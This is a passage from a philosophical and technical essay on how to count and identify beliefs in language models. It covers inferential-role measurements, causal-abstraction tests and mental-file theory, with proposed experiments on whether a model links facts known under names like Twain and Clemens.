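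In another respect, the condition is too weak. Under ordinary probability, a thinker who is certain of something stays certain of it under any supposition they give a nonzero probability. So if someone is certain that Paris is in France and that $7+5=12$, the two beliefs would have the same role. To tell them apart, we have to ask what the thinker would conclude if Paris weren't in France, a possibility they have ruled out. Researchers can test this in a network by changing the state and observing what happens, whereas with a person they can only ask.

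### Long arms and short arms

A belief's short-armed role stays within the thinker, which for a language model means it runs from input tokens to output tokens. A long-armed role also includes the things in the world that cause the inputs and the things that the outputs bring about. Gilbert Harman defended the long-armed version. On his approach, the role of a model's belief about Twain would include Twain himself, who is connected to the model through a chain of biographers and training text.

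Short-armed roles give beliefs narrow content, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* explains as content determined entirely by a thinker's intrinsic properties. A model trained on Earth and its duplicate on Twin Earth have the same short-armed roles, so their water beliefs have the same narrow content, though one model's are about H₂O and the other's are about XYZ. Philosophers who want to account for both the shared narrow content and the different referents often adopt a two-factor theory, which treats role and referent as separate parts of content. Pitt's *Loar's Compromised Internalism* describes Brian Loar's version, which pairs a narrow "psychological" content with a wide "social" one. Harman's long-armed roles account for much of the same content without dividing it in two, and Block has argued that the two approaches don't differ in substance.

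In Block's example, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same referent but different roles. With the word "I", the role can be the same while the referent differs. If you and I both say "I am ill", we follow the same rule, that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but we make claims about different people. Similarly, two copies of a model in separate conversations could both conclude "I have made a mistake". An auditor who logged only short-armed roles, those internal to the model, would record one belief, even though one copy might be right and the other wrong.

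Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked why the two factors, inferential role and truth conditions, should match. Why couldn't a state have the role of "water is greenish" and yet be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block replies that anyone who accepts both roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they treat them as two parts of meaning. That is a fair defence, but even if interpretability researchers measure a state's role perfectly, they still have to find out separately what the state is about.

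Role theories suit language models, which learn mostly from how words relate to other words. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of meaning comes from these relations anyway. For example, a postage stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The stamps we have seen can't determine the concept, because we can imagine stamps made of clear glass or stamps that exist only online. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

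Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that models have referential as well as inferential semantics. He suspects that even people who deny models any semantics would, if pressed, grant them inferential semantics, because models are too small to memorise most of their training text and have to infer some of it. So a researcher who doubts that a model's states refer to anything can still sort those states by their role in inference.

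### Turning a role into a measurement

Nobody can list every inference that a state takes part in, but a researcher can sample them. She chooses a set of questions and records how probable the model makes the answer "yes" to each. Then she intervenes on one state, for example by pushing the model's representation of a statement towards "true" by a fixed amount, and asks the questions again. If $p_i$ is the probability of "yes" to question $i$ before the change and $p_i(s)$ is the probability after a change to state $s$, the role of $s$ is the vector of shifts

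$$r(s) = \big(p_1(s) - p_1,\ \dots,\ p_n(s) - p_n\big)$$

and the distance between two states is the average difference between their shifts:

$$d(s,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| r_i(s) - r_i(t) \right|$$

She picks a threshold and calls two states the same belief if the distance between them is no greater than that.

Suppose she tries this on a model that is unsure about three statements, using just two questions. The first is whether an exhibition on river pilots should include Mark Twain, and the second is whether any American novelist ever worked on a river. These figures are invented:

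| Statement pushed towards "true" | Shift on the exhibition | Shift on novelists |
|---|---|---|
| A: Mark Twain piloted steamboats | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| B: The author of *Huckleberry Finn* piloted steamboats | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| C: Samuel Clemens piloted steamboats | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The distance from A to B is $(0.15 + 0.01)/2 = 0.08$. The distance from B to C is also 0.08, and from A to C it is 0.15. With a threshold of 0.10, A and B are the same belief, and so are B and C, but A and C are different beliefs. This is impossible if "same" has its usual meaning, because sameness is transitive.

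It also leaves her with no number of beliefs to report. Reporting one merges A and C, which the test told apart. Reporting three separates A from B and B from C, though the test matched both pairs. Reporting two means grouping B with either A or C, with no reason to choose one over the other.

She could set the threshold at zero, since having exactly the same shifts is transitive. But measurements are noisy, and almost any two states will differ in the third decimal place, so she would find as many beliefs as states. Or she could count A, B and C as one belief because a chain of matches connects them. But ten steps of 0.08 in the same direction would link two states that are 0.80 apart, and one of them may barely affect questions that the other almost settles.

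If she requires every pair in a group to match, she avoids long chains, but A and B could form a group without C, or B and C without A. She could also pick some standard examples in advance and assign each state to the nearest one, with a fixed rule for ties. This always gives a definite count, but the count depends on which examples she picks, and two nearly identical states can end up in different groups.

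The most useful repair is to check whether the problem arises in the data. If the states form tight groups, with distances below 0.05 within each group and above 0.40 between groups, then any threshold between those values gives the same groups and count. If there are no such gaps, the researcher should report the distances without a count.

Even a clear gap depends on which questions she asks. If she adds eight questions on which A and C produce identical shifts, the distance between them falls from 0.15 to 0.03, and they count as the same belief. If she adds questions whose answers depend on which name appears, the distance may grow again. She needs a reason for counting some questions as part of the role and not others.

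### If every inference counts

The simplest rule is that every inference a belief supports helps determine which belief it is. This is holism, which Fodor and Lepore attacked in a 1992 book. Suppose a model believes that Twain piloted steamboats and then learns that steamboats burned wood. It can now infer that Twain worked near a wood fire, which it couldn't do before. Because the old belief's role has changed, the rule says the model has replaced it with a different belief. The same happens to its other beliefs about steamboats, and through them to much else. Under this rule, no belief stays the same when the model learns something new, and two models that differ in any belief have none in common. A thought log that used the rule couldn't track a belief from one entry to the next.

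Holism also makes it harder to work out the role of a phrase from the roles of its words. In an example Block discusses, someone who thinks rattling snakes are especially dangerous infers "this is dangerous" from "this is a rattling snake", but might not infer it from "this is rattling" or "this is a snake". A holist can build the inference into the roles of both words, but then has to do the same for every other combination in which those words occur.

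Many role theorists therefore hold that only some inferences determine which belief someone has. Traditionally, these are the analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone, like the step from "brother" to "male". Christopher Peacocke preferred inferences that a thinker finds "primitively compelling", and Paul Horwich preferred the basic regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. Learning about wood fires changes none of these, so the steamboat belief remains the same belief.

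W. V. Quine objects that there is no scientifically respectable way to separate truths of meaning from truths of fact. For example, there is no such way to tell whether being a mammal is part of the meaning of "whale" or something people discovered about whales. Fodor and Lepore argue that without this distinction, role theorists must return to holism. Block replies that an inference can be basic in explaining how someone uses a word without being true by meaning. On his account, such inferences fix narrow content, which doesn't involve truth at all.

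This may be enough for "and" and "brother", but it helps little with names. Luke, the logic student, referred to Peano while believing almost nothing true about him, so it is hard to find an inference that everyone who uses a name has to make. If there is no such inference, "Twain", "Clemens" and "Peano" all have the same privileged role. A two-factor theorist can distinguish "Peano" from the other two by its referent, but "Twain" and "Clemens" share a referent as well as a role, so the theorist again cannot explain Fred's grief.

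Block also suggests settling for roles that are similar enough, which may be all that psychology needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an objection from Fodor and Lepore. We have to measure the similarity of two people's roles by counting the inferences they share, but they share an inference only if it involves the same concepts, and sameness of concepts is what we were trying to explain.

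Measuring with questions avoids the worst of this problem, because a researcher can check that two questions have the same text without knowing what the text means to the model. This check is enough within a single model, though the same text might raise different questions for two different models. Researchers who settle for similar inferential roles can say how alike two beliefs are, but they may never get a count, because similarity isn't transitive.

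### One cause behind many answers

Gareth Evans and Martin Davies looked instead for a single cause behind a pattern of inferences. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's version to language models and explains it with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist sights with "Paris" or "Berlin". The network may have memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, so that a different process produces each answer, or one component may help produce all of them. Davies calls the second kind of network causally systematic with respect to that pattern, and he requires this for tacit knowledge.

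Quine also asked how we could tell which of several sets of rules guides a speaker if they all fit what the speaker says. Intervening on a network answers this question. Researchers can tell the two toy networks apart even if they give the same answers, because changing a shared component in one alters every answer about the Eiffel Tower, while changing a memorised sentence in the other alters only one.

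Davies's condition handles holism better than the other replies do. When the model learns about wood fires and draws new conclusions, the component behind the steamboat belief can stay the same even though its role grows, so a researcher who counts components still finds one. Having the same component as a cause is also a transitive relation, provided that components have clear boundaries.

Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations couldn't meet his conditions. They represent "coffee" by slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single property of the input engages the same component every time. Budding replies that similar patterns may be enough, because language models represent related words by similar patterns and may then process them in similar ways. Budding cites an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited the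 weights of the early language model GPT-J so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's responses to most paraphrases of the edited sentence also changed, while its responses about most unrelated facts didn't, as we would expect if the edit had changed a shared component.

Budding calls this preliminary. Neither result was perfect, and Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the researchers changed the place where the fact was stored. Networks often do the same job in several layers, so a model's answers about a fact might have several partial causes, none of which accounts for all the answers.

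Davies's condition also applies only relative to a pattern, which someone has to choose. Budding groups the sentences about the Eiffel Tower because they all concern the same fact. A researcher unsure whether to group questions about Clemens with questions about Twain can at least test both groupings. If one component is behind the answers under both names, changing it will change both sets, but if each name has its own component, changing one will leave the other name's answers unchanged.

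### Information, use and error

This helps only if the component represents something. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

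Harding tests for information with probes. Let $Z$ be the property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and $h$ the activations. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty about $Z$ at the start and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations. A probe's expected loss, the standard measure of its error, can't be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$. So if the loss is small, the activations must carry at least $H(Z)$ minus that loss.

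To test whether a system uses information in its activations, researchers reduce that information and see whether the system gets worse at its task. They don't know how the rest of the network uses the activations, so Harding asks for a change that makes every plausible probe less certain, not just the one they trained. The same activations also carry information about other properties, and a change aimed at one can disturb another. This is also a problem for the role measurement, because when a researcher pushes the statement about Twain towards "true", some of the shifts may come from another property that changed with it.

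Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the mistake by saying that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb, but this explanation makes sense only if the model's states can be wrong.

Role theories have trouble accounting for error. Someone who says that $57 + 65 = 5$ may have added badly, or may have correctly computed another function that gives 5 for those numbers. Block, who takes the example from Saul Kripke, points out that a person who adds badly and a person who computes the other function could give the same answers. If everything a state leads to helps fix its content, every mistake risks becoming a true belief about something else. A two-factor theory avoids this for the imagined model. The model's belief about Clemens has its own role, but it refers to the man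 who piloted steamboats, so the model can still be wrong about him.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) uses conditions similar to Harding's first two but drops the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so a test for representation needn't include misrepresentation. That may be right for deciding whether a state represents anything, but it is less convincing for deciding which belief the state is, since we have to tell a false belief about Clemens from a belief about somebody else.

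### Swapping states between runs

Harding's conditions apply to one property at a time, but researchers who use causal abstraction test a whole hypothesis about how a network gets from its input to its answer. They write down a simple algorithm with named variables, match each variable to some part of the network's activations, and check whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. They usually make this change with an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the network into another.

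Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use sentences like one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, ending "Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other person. They then run the network on another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver, and copy the activations matched to that variable into the run about the mango. With the same swap, the algorithm treats Juana as the giver and answers "Kristi". The swap succeeds if the network also switches to "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that succeed.

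Whether an algorithm fits a network depends on how researchers match the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. They can match variables to single neurons, directions in activation space, or any quantity that a second network can compute from the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task perfectly fits any network that does the task if the match is unrestricted.

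Two of the assumptions explain why: each layer's activations preserve everything about the input, and for any possible answer, each layer has some activations that produce it. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the input, work out the algorithm's answer and substitute activations that produce that answer. The map then computes the algorithm that researchers were hoping to find in the network.

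This also happens in practice. With a flexible non-linear map, the mango algorithm reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. Linear maps, which can only pick out directions, came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own success at the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representation, but admit they can't justify this inference formally.

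The flexible map failed when the team tested it on names absent from its training sentences, which suggests that it had memorised much of what it needed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, no pretrained language model was known to realise a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. But Sutter and colleagues cite what they consider strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they advise deciding case by case. Restricting the map to directions seems a reasonable but unproven assumption for language models.

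This matters for a model that answers yes to both steamboat sentences. One algorithm looks up a single record of the man whichever name it is given, while another keeps a record for each name, with the steamboats in both. They give the same answers, so an unrestricted map could fit either one to the model perfectly, and the researcher could report one belief or two as she liked. To learn anything, she has to decide beforehand what kind of map to allow and test it on people and facts she didn't use to train it.

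### Two beliefs about one man

If the imagined model keeps listing Twain as a river pilot but not Clemens, its two states have different roles on any set of questions that uses both names extensively. By this rule, "Twain piloted steamboats" and "Clemens piloted steamboats" are two beliefs for this model, and it holds the first but doubts the second.

A two-factor theorist would keep both lines in the thought log and note beside each that it concerns the same man. Because the log treats them as separate beliefs, a lie detector should not flag the model's doubt about Clemens as a lie.

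The verdict is less certain once the model learns that Twain was Clemens. It will probably apply most conclusions about one name to the other, but it may still link "Twain" with the novels and "Clemens" with the family. We would then count two beliefs under a strict threshold and one under a looser threshold, and the distances alone don't determine which to use. It would help to know whether one component now underlies both sets of answers, or whether the model still has two components with a learned connection between them.

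## Two representations of one thing: keep apart, link or merge

A model that learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens could merge the information it has under the two names, or keep two separate bodies of information and link them. Philosophers who study this choice in people use the term "mental file" for a store in which a thinker gathers what it takes to be information about one thing. Files also give a way to tell beliefs apart, since two states are the same belief if they ascribe the same property in the same file.

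### Files and their contents

Michael Lockwood and Peter Strawson introduced mental files into philosophy in the early 1970s to explain how anyone can learn something from a sentence like "Twain is Clemens". Goodman (2024), in *Mental Files*, quotes Strawson's picture of the mind as a machine with a card for each thing it can identify. When the machine receives "Twain smoked cigars", it writes the new fact on the Twain card. When it receives "Twain is Clemens", it copies both cards onto a new one headed with both names and throws the old ones away. If the Twain card had ten entries and the Clemens card had six, with four in common, the total falls from sixteen entries to twelve, even though the person has learned something.

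In 1980, John Perry used files to explain what it is to go on believing something. He imagines writing on a card, on the first day of class, that the student in the first seat to his left has blonde hair, was born in Ottumwa and is wearing a red sweater. Later he erases the seat and changes the sweater line to "once wore a red sweater". At the next lecture she sits somewhere else, and he uses what is left on the card to recognise her. Although other lines have changed, Perry still believes that she was born in Ottumwa if he still has the same card and that line is still on it.

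François Recanati, who developed the fullest version of the theory, compares a file to a container, which stays the same whatever it holds. In *Mental Files*, Murez and Recanati (2016) distinguish the file, the information in it, and the relations that connect it to something in the world, such as seeing a person or reading about him. These relations fix what the file is about. A file on Twain could therefore contain only false information and still be about Twain, much as Luke's belief was about Peano.

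In this theory the belief about steamboats is the pair

$$\langle f,\ \text{having piloted steamboats} \rangle$$

where $f$ is a file. The Russellian account had the man himself in that place. A thinker with two files on one man can have two beliefs about his death, which is why Fred could read about Twain and not grieve for Clemens. Unlike sorting by whole inferential role, the file theory also lets the steamboat belief survive the news about wood fires, because the file and the entry stay the same.

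Two psychiatric delusions provide some evidence that people's mental files are distinct from the information in them. Patients with the Capgras delusion insist that someone who looks exactly like a person they know is not that person. Patients with the Fregoli delusion think that people who look nothing like an acquaintance are that acquaintance. Sam Wilkinson, whose work Murez and Recanati summarise, explains Capgras as opening too many files and Fregoli as opening too few. Both delusions would be much harder to understand if people identified others only by descriptions.

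### One name with two files, and one file with two people

A single name may need more than one file, as a case in Kripke's *A Puzzle About Belief* shows. Peter hears of a famous pianist called Paderewski and agrees that he had musical talent. Later, among different people, he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski, who is in fact the same man. Peter doubts that politicians can play, so he concludes that there were two men with the same name, and says that the prime minister had no musical talent.

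A log that grouped Peter's beliefs by name would show him believing that Paderewski had musical talent and that he had none. Kripke thinks this is plainly wrong, since Peter has made no logical mistake, and concludes that our ordinary ways of reporting beliefs may break down in such cases. He doesn't propose files as a solution, but a file theorist can say that Peter has two files labelled "Paderewski", each of them consistent.

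In a language model, the word "Paderewski" produces the same initial vectors whether the text is about music or politics. If the model has two files for him, the surrounding words must determine which one it uses. The philosopher Aidan Gray argues that a competent speaker can have two files under one name only if one contains information that the other lacks. This seems right for a model reading text, which would otherwise have no way to choose between the files. A researcher who looks for Peter's mistake in a model should therefore keep the name fixed and vary the topic around it.

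The reverse mistake is conflation, in which one file collects information about two things. Ball's *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files* gives an example that he says is based on a true story. Two philosophers are named Barry Smith. One works on mind and language in London, and the other is an ontologist in Buffalo. Someone who has heard of both but thinks they are the same person infers that a philosopher of mind and language works in Buffalo, and assumes he divides his time between the two cities. Language models seem likely to make this mistake often, since many people in their training text share a name.

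Gareth Evans held that such a file is about the dominant source of its information, which can change. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later a stranger settles there whom the older villagers take for Turnip. At first their file is still about the man who left, but as they see more of the newcomer it fills up with facts about him, and eventually the name refers to the newcomer. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply this to an imagined credit-scoring system. Its file on a woman called Lucie is about her if she is the dominant source of its data, even if some of the data came from somebody else. They add that what counts as dominant probably depends in part on the interests of the people interpreting the system. If so, a conflated file may have no settled referent, in which case sorting the model's beliefs by referent will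 give no settled answer.

### Trading on identity

The main work of a file is to let beliefs combine. Someone who believes that Twain smoked cigars and that Twain piloted steamboats can conclude that somebody did both:

$$Fa,\ Ga \ \vdash\ \exists x\,(Fx \wedge Gx)$$

If the second belief is about "Clemens", the thinker needs one more premise:

$$Fa,\ Gb,\ a=b \ \vdash\ \exists x\,(Fx \wedge Gx)$$

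John Campbell calls the shorter inference, the kind that Fred drew about his neighbour, "trading on identity".

At some point a thinker must treat two beliefs as being about one thing without relying on a further premise that they are. Suppose the shorter inference did have an extra premise, that Twain is Twain, which was left out because it is obvious. That premise also uses the name "Twain", so it helps only if its Twain is the Twain of both beliefs. Guaranteeing that would take two more premises, which would use the name again, and so on without end. Recanati's *Mental Files and Identity* collects replies from several philosophers who make this argument.

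Kent Bach had a more practical reason for putting such beliefs in one file. A thinker with a hundred separately stored beliefs about an old schoolfriend would need 4,950 identity beliefs to cover every pair, and storing the hundred together makes these unnecessary. But Campbell's point would hold even for a thinker with unlimited memory, and it also holds for a thought log. If the lines of a log are only sentences, adding another sentence can't show that two of them concern the same thing for the system.

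### Sameness as a relation between pairs

Kit Fine's relational view (2007) keeps this point without using files. On his view, "Twain" and "Clemens", taken singly, stand for the same man and need not differ in meaning at all. They differ only in how they pair up. Two uses of "Twain" can represent the man *as the same*, while a use of "Twain" and a use of "Clemens" do not, even for someone who knows that he was one man. Fine's test is whether a person who understands what is said could sensibly ask if it is the same man. If you tell me that Twain smoked and that Twain piloted steamboats, and I ask whether you mean the same man, I haven't understood you, but the question would be sensible if you had used "Clemens" the second time. Heck's "formally related" beliefs are close to this idea.

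A file theorist would explain Fine's relation by saying that the two beliefs are in one file. This commits the theorist to more than Fine needs, because if every belief is in exactly one file, then being in the same file is transitive. Fine's relation might not be transitive, and the rest of Ball's story suggests it isn't.

The thinker decides that nobody could have distinguished himself in both fields, so there must be two Barry Smiths. He now judges that Barry Smith is not an ontologist, meaning the man in London, and that Barry Smith does not work in London, meaning the man in Buffalo. He treats the first judgment as being about the same man as his old belief about London, and the second as being about the same man as his old belief about Buffalo. When he drew his mistaken conclusion, he treated the two old beliefs as being about one man. If this relation were transitive, he would also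 treat the two new judgments as being about one man, but he doesn't.

One can keep the relation transitive by specifying when it holds, since the two old beliefs shared a file before the discovery but not after it. Ball doubts that Recanati can accept all that this involves, because on Recanati's view the old mixed file referred to nobody, while the two new files each refer to a man. But that difficulty concerns what the thinker's words meant earlier, so specifying the time is enough for someone who only wants to know which beliefs a system combines at a given time. Fine's approach is still the safer starting point for experiments, because a researcher can measure whether two beliefs combine without first assuming that there are files. If the pairs fall into transitive groups, she can call the groups files.

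### Linking without merging

Strawson's machine merged its cards as soon as it received the information that Twain was Clemens. Recanati thinks people more often link two files, which lets them use information from both in one inference while the files remain distinct. One reason is that people are often unsure, and someone who is 80% confident that two names belong to one man can easily undo a link, whereas merging the files would lose the record of which fact came with which name. Another reason is that the files may still have different uses. Recanati imagines seeing a man cutting his grass and realising that he is Noam Chomsky. After recognising him, Recanati still uses one file for what he learns by looking at the man and the other for what he has read about Chomsky over the years.

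Recanati makes an exception for what he calls encyclopedia entries, the long-lasting files that go with names and take in information from any source. He thinks a person should have only one for each thing, and that having two reflects a mistake. By that standard, a well-informed thinker should have a single entry for Twain and Clemens. But this is a norm, and training a network to predict text isn't guaranteed to produce a system that meets it.

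### A test for each relation

Large current models already know who Twain was, so suppose a researcher invents a novelist, Ada Holm, who publishes as R. Pell. The researcher trains a model on texts about Holm's life and on others about Pell's books. She then trains it on one new fact, that R. Pell keeps bees, and asks in a fresh conversation whether Ada Holm keeps bees. She asks once demanding an immediate answer, once letting the model reason in writing first, and once telling it that Holm is Pell.

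| Relation between the files | Immediate answer | Written reasoning | Identity stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate | No | No | Yes |

If the files are merged, the fact is stored in one shared file, and the model can retrieve it using either name. If they are linked, the model needs the identity as a premise, but it can recall the identity and write it down. If they are separate, the model has no such premise to recall, and it succeeds in the last column only because the researcher has just taught it the identity, at least for that conversation. Linked and separate files give the same results in the first and last columns, so only the written reasoning distinguishes them.

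Real answers come as probabilities, so she needs a measure of how much of the new fact has transferred. Let $\Delta_P$ be the rise in the probability of "yes" for Pell, the name she taught, $\Delta_H$ the rise for Holm, and $\Delta_C$ the rise for an unrelated novelist. The share that transfers is

$$T = \frac{\Delta_H - \Delta_C}{\Delta_P - \Delta_C}$$

Suppose all three probabilities start at 0.05 and training raises them to 0.85 for Pell, 0.65 for Holm and 0.25 for the unrelated novelist. The rises are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.20. Subtracting the unrelated novelist's rise from the other two gives $T = 0.40/0.60$, or about 0.67. Without that subtraction she would have calculated $0.60/0.80$, or 0.75, which is higher because it includes what the model learned about novelists in general keeping bees.

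This test may not distinguish linked files from merged ones. Recanati's links let information flow freely, and a model might use one so quickly that it needs no written reasoning. It would then answer yes in every column, as if the files were merged. To separate the two cases, the researcher can tell the model that Holm and Pell have turned out to be different people, then ask which of them keeps bees. The model should still have the bees under Pell if it has two linked files, but with one merged file it can no longer tell which facts belonged to whom, unless it also stored where each fact came from. Ball expects the same trouble for people, who may no longer be able to assign some facts in a conflated file to anybody.

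### What can mislead the test

A model that fails to combine two facts can look as if it keeps them in separate files. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes the clearest example. Researchers trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts that together answered a question. The models recalled each fact perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. A model like this could have learned both that Pell keeps bees and that Holm is Pell and still fail the first column. Newer models may combine facts better than these old ones, but the result is a good reason never to rely on immediate answers alone to conclude that files are separate.

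Models also learn some names better than others. *LMEnt* (2025), which presents tools for tracing what models learn back to their training text, found that for common facts, correct answers were associated with slightly more training passages that explicitly mentioned both the subject and the answer. A model might answer wrongly about the bees when asked about "Ada Holm" simply because its training text rarely used that name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even for real people, models often answer differently about the same fact when the name changes. The researcher should therefore train the model on both names equally often and check that it can learn other facts under each.

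Spelling can mislead in the other direction, because "Ada Holm" and "A. Holm" share a token or two, and transfer between them may owe more to that overlap than to any file. Stating that the names refer to the same person can mislead too, because a prompt that puts them side by side could raise the probability of "yes" however it relates them. A good control is to state a false identity, such as that Holm is some third novelist, and check that the fact about bees doesn't transfer. The test also requires teaching that fact through training. If the researcher states it earlier in the same conversation, the model can retrieve it from the text, where it may track who has which property with temporary tags called binding identifiers, so she learns little about its lasting files.

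### The city with a code name

In the experiments so far, the researcher decides whether the model learns the identity. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) found that models could sometimes work it out. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337", which in one case stood for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these and other cities. They used only other cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no near neighbour would reveal the answer, and deliberately added some error to the distances. Each code name had about 5,000 training examples, and none stated which city it was.

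The team then asked the model what City 50337 was, without clues in the prompt and without letting it reason in writing. Across ten trained copies, the models named the right city 56% of the time on average, compared with 20% for a random guess among the five. The models also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. When the clues, up to 200 of them, were in the prompt instead of the training data, the model essentially failed, so it had probably worked out the cities during training and not when asked.

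By the test above, the model behaved about half the time as it would if the files were merged. It had learned about French food under "Paris" and gave that information under a code name, without anyone stating that the two were the same. A quick link between separate files would also explain this. The questions only tested whether information learned under "Paris" was available under the code name. Showing a merger would also require teaching the model something new about City 50337 and asking for it under "Paris".

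Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied similar tasks in a newer model, Gemma 3 12B. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a single vector, which they added to the activations wherever the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the model already has a representation of the city, which other parts of the network use for many purposes, and that the vector pushes the code name's activations towards it. If that is right, the model has learned a new name for a file it already had, rather than building a second file and linking it to the first.

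However, in a parallel task where the code names stood for simple arithmetic functions, the learned vectors were almost nothing like the expected difference, the activations for the real name minus those for the code name. Retraining from a different random start also gave a different vector. Two names can therefore give access to the same knowledge without having similar activations, so a researcher who compared only the vectors might wrongly report two files.

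This picture may also explain why the models in the two-hop experiment failed where these succeeded. Those models had to combine two new facts, while these only had to connect a new code name for Paris to knowledge they already used in many ways. This is a guess, since none of these studies compared the two tasks directly.

Later work found models making similar inferences about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure code could describe its code as insecure, and one trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act as if it lived in that century. The bird result shows that training on a narrow topic can shift a model's answers on unrelated topics, so tests for files need an unrelated name for comparison. Without one, a general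 shift would look like transfer between two names.

### Whether "file" is only a metaphor

Cappelen and Dever use the theory of mental files but concede that heads contain no files, labels or cabinets, and that the metaphor can mislead. Goodman describes two ways it does. First, philosophers usually take the concept of Twain to be part of the belief that Twain smoked, but if the concept is a file and the belief is an entry in it, the belief is also part of the concept. Second, it is unclear where to file a belief about two people, such as the belief that Twain befriended William Dean Howells. It could go in Twain's file, Howells's or both, and each choice is a claim about how the mind works that needs evidence.

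Goodman and Gray answer that minds sort representations by whether they concern the same thing, without needing files to contain them. Strawson also offered a second picture that fits this view well, a map on which every known thing is a dot and every belief is a line. For example, a line for "befriended" runs from Twain's dot to Howells's, and neither dot contains it. Jim Pryor has since developed a similar idea using graphs. On this picture, merged files become one dot with two names, linked files become two dots joined by a line for identity, and separate files become two dots with no such line.

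Graphs are a better model of neural networks than filing cabinets are, since a network need not keep its facts about Twain in a separate compartment. The file theorist has to defend a claim about which facts combine, and the test with Holm and Pell measures that without assuming the facts share a container.

This reply also addresses Michael Murez and Gregory Bochner's charge that Recanati's account is circular. If facts go into one file because the thinker takes them to be about one thing, the file can't explain why the thinker takes them that way. Recanati answers that the binding can happen below the level of judgment, as it does in vision. In a language model, training could bind two names together without anything in the model first having to judge that they refer to the same thing.

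The file metaphor misleads about degrees, because two cards are either merged or separate, while $T$ can take intermediate values such as 0.67. As with the distances between roles, talk of files is harmless if the values for many pairs of names cluster near 0 and 1. Otherwise, the researcher should report the values themselves.

### What to write in the log

The quoted sentences in Chalmers's log don't show which names the system treats as standing for the same thing, and adding more sentences won't help. To fix this, we can give each file, or each dot on the map, its own label and use the labels instead of names in the entries. An entry would then read "Believes, to degree 0.97: $f_1$ piloted steamboats", and a separate list would show which names lead the system to $f_1$.

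| Finding | Labels and names | Identity among the system's beliefs | Researcher's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | $f_1$: "Mark Twain", "Samuel Clemens" | None needed | Refers to Twain |
| Linked | $f_1$: "Mark Twain"; $f_2$: "Samuel Clemens" | "$f_1$ is $f_2$", with its degree | Both refer to Twain |
| Separate | $f_1$: "Mark Twain"; $f_2$: "Samuel Clemens" | None | Both refer to Twain |
| One name, two files | $f_1$: "Paderewski" in talk of music; $f_2$: "Paderewski" in talk of politics | None | Both refer to Paderewski |
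| Conflated | $f_1$: "Barry Smith" | None | Two men are sources |

Researchers have to keep the last column separate from the system's own attitudes, because it comes from facts about the world and the training text. If they mixed the two in the log, they would credit the model with knowing that Twain was Clemens when only the researchers knew.

With the identity and its degree on record, we can also check whether the beliefs fit together. Suppose the model believes to degree 0.97 that $f_1$ piloted steamboats and to degree $q$ that $f_1$ is $f_2$. By the rules of probability, its degree of belief that $f_2$ piloted steamboats should be at least

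$$0.97 + q - 1$$

If $q$ is 0.90, this minimum is 0.87, and a model that gives Clemens 0.10 is either failing to combine its information or concealing some of it. A lie detector should flag that answer, and the next step is to see whether the figure rises when the model reasons in writing. If $q$ is 0.05, the minimum is 0.02, so 0.10 is consistent and the model just lacks information.

Every label and link also needs a date, since files merge and split. After a merge, the log should keep the old labels and the entries that belonged to each. The model may no longer distinguish facts learned about Clemens from facts learned about Twain, and if the identification turns out to be wrong, the log may be the only record of which facts belonged to which name.

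## Do language models know the same facts under different names?

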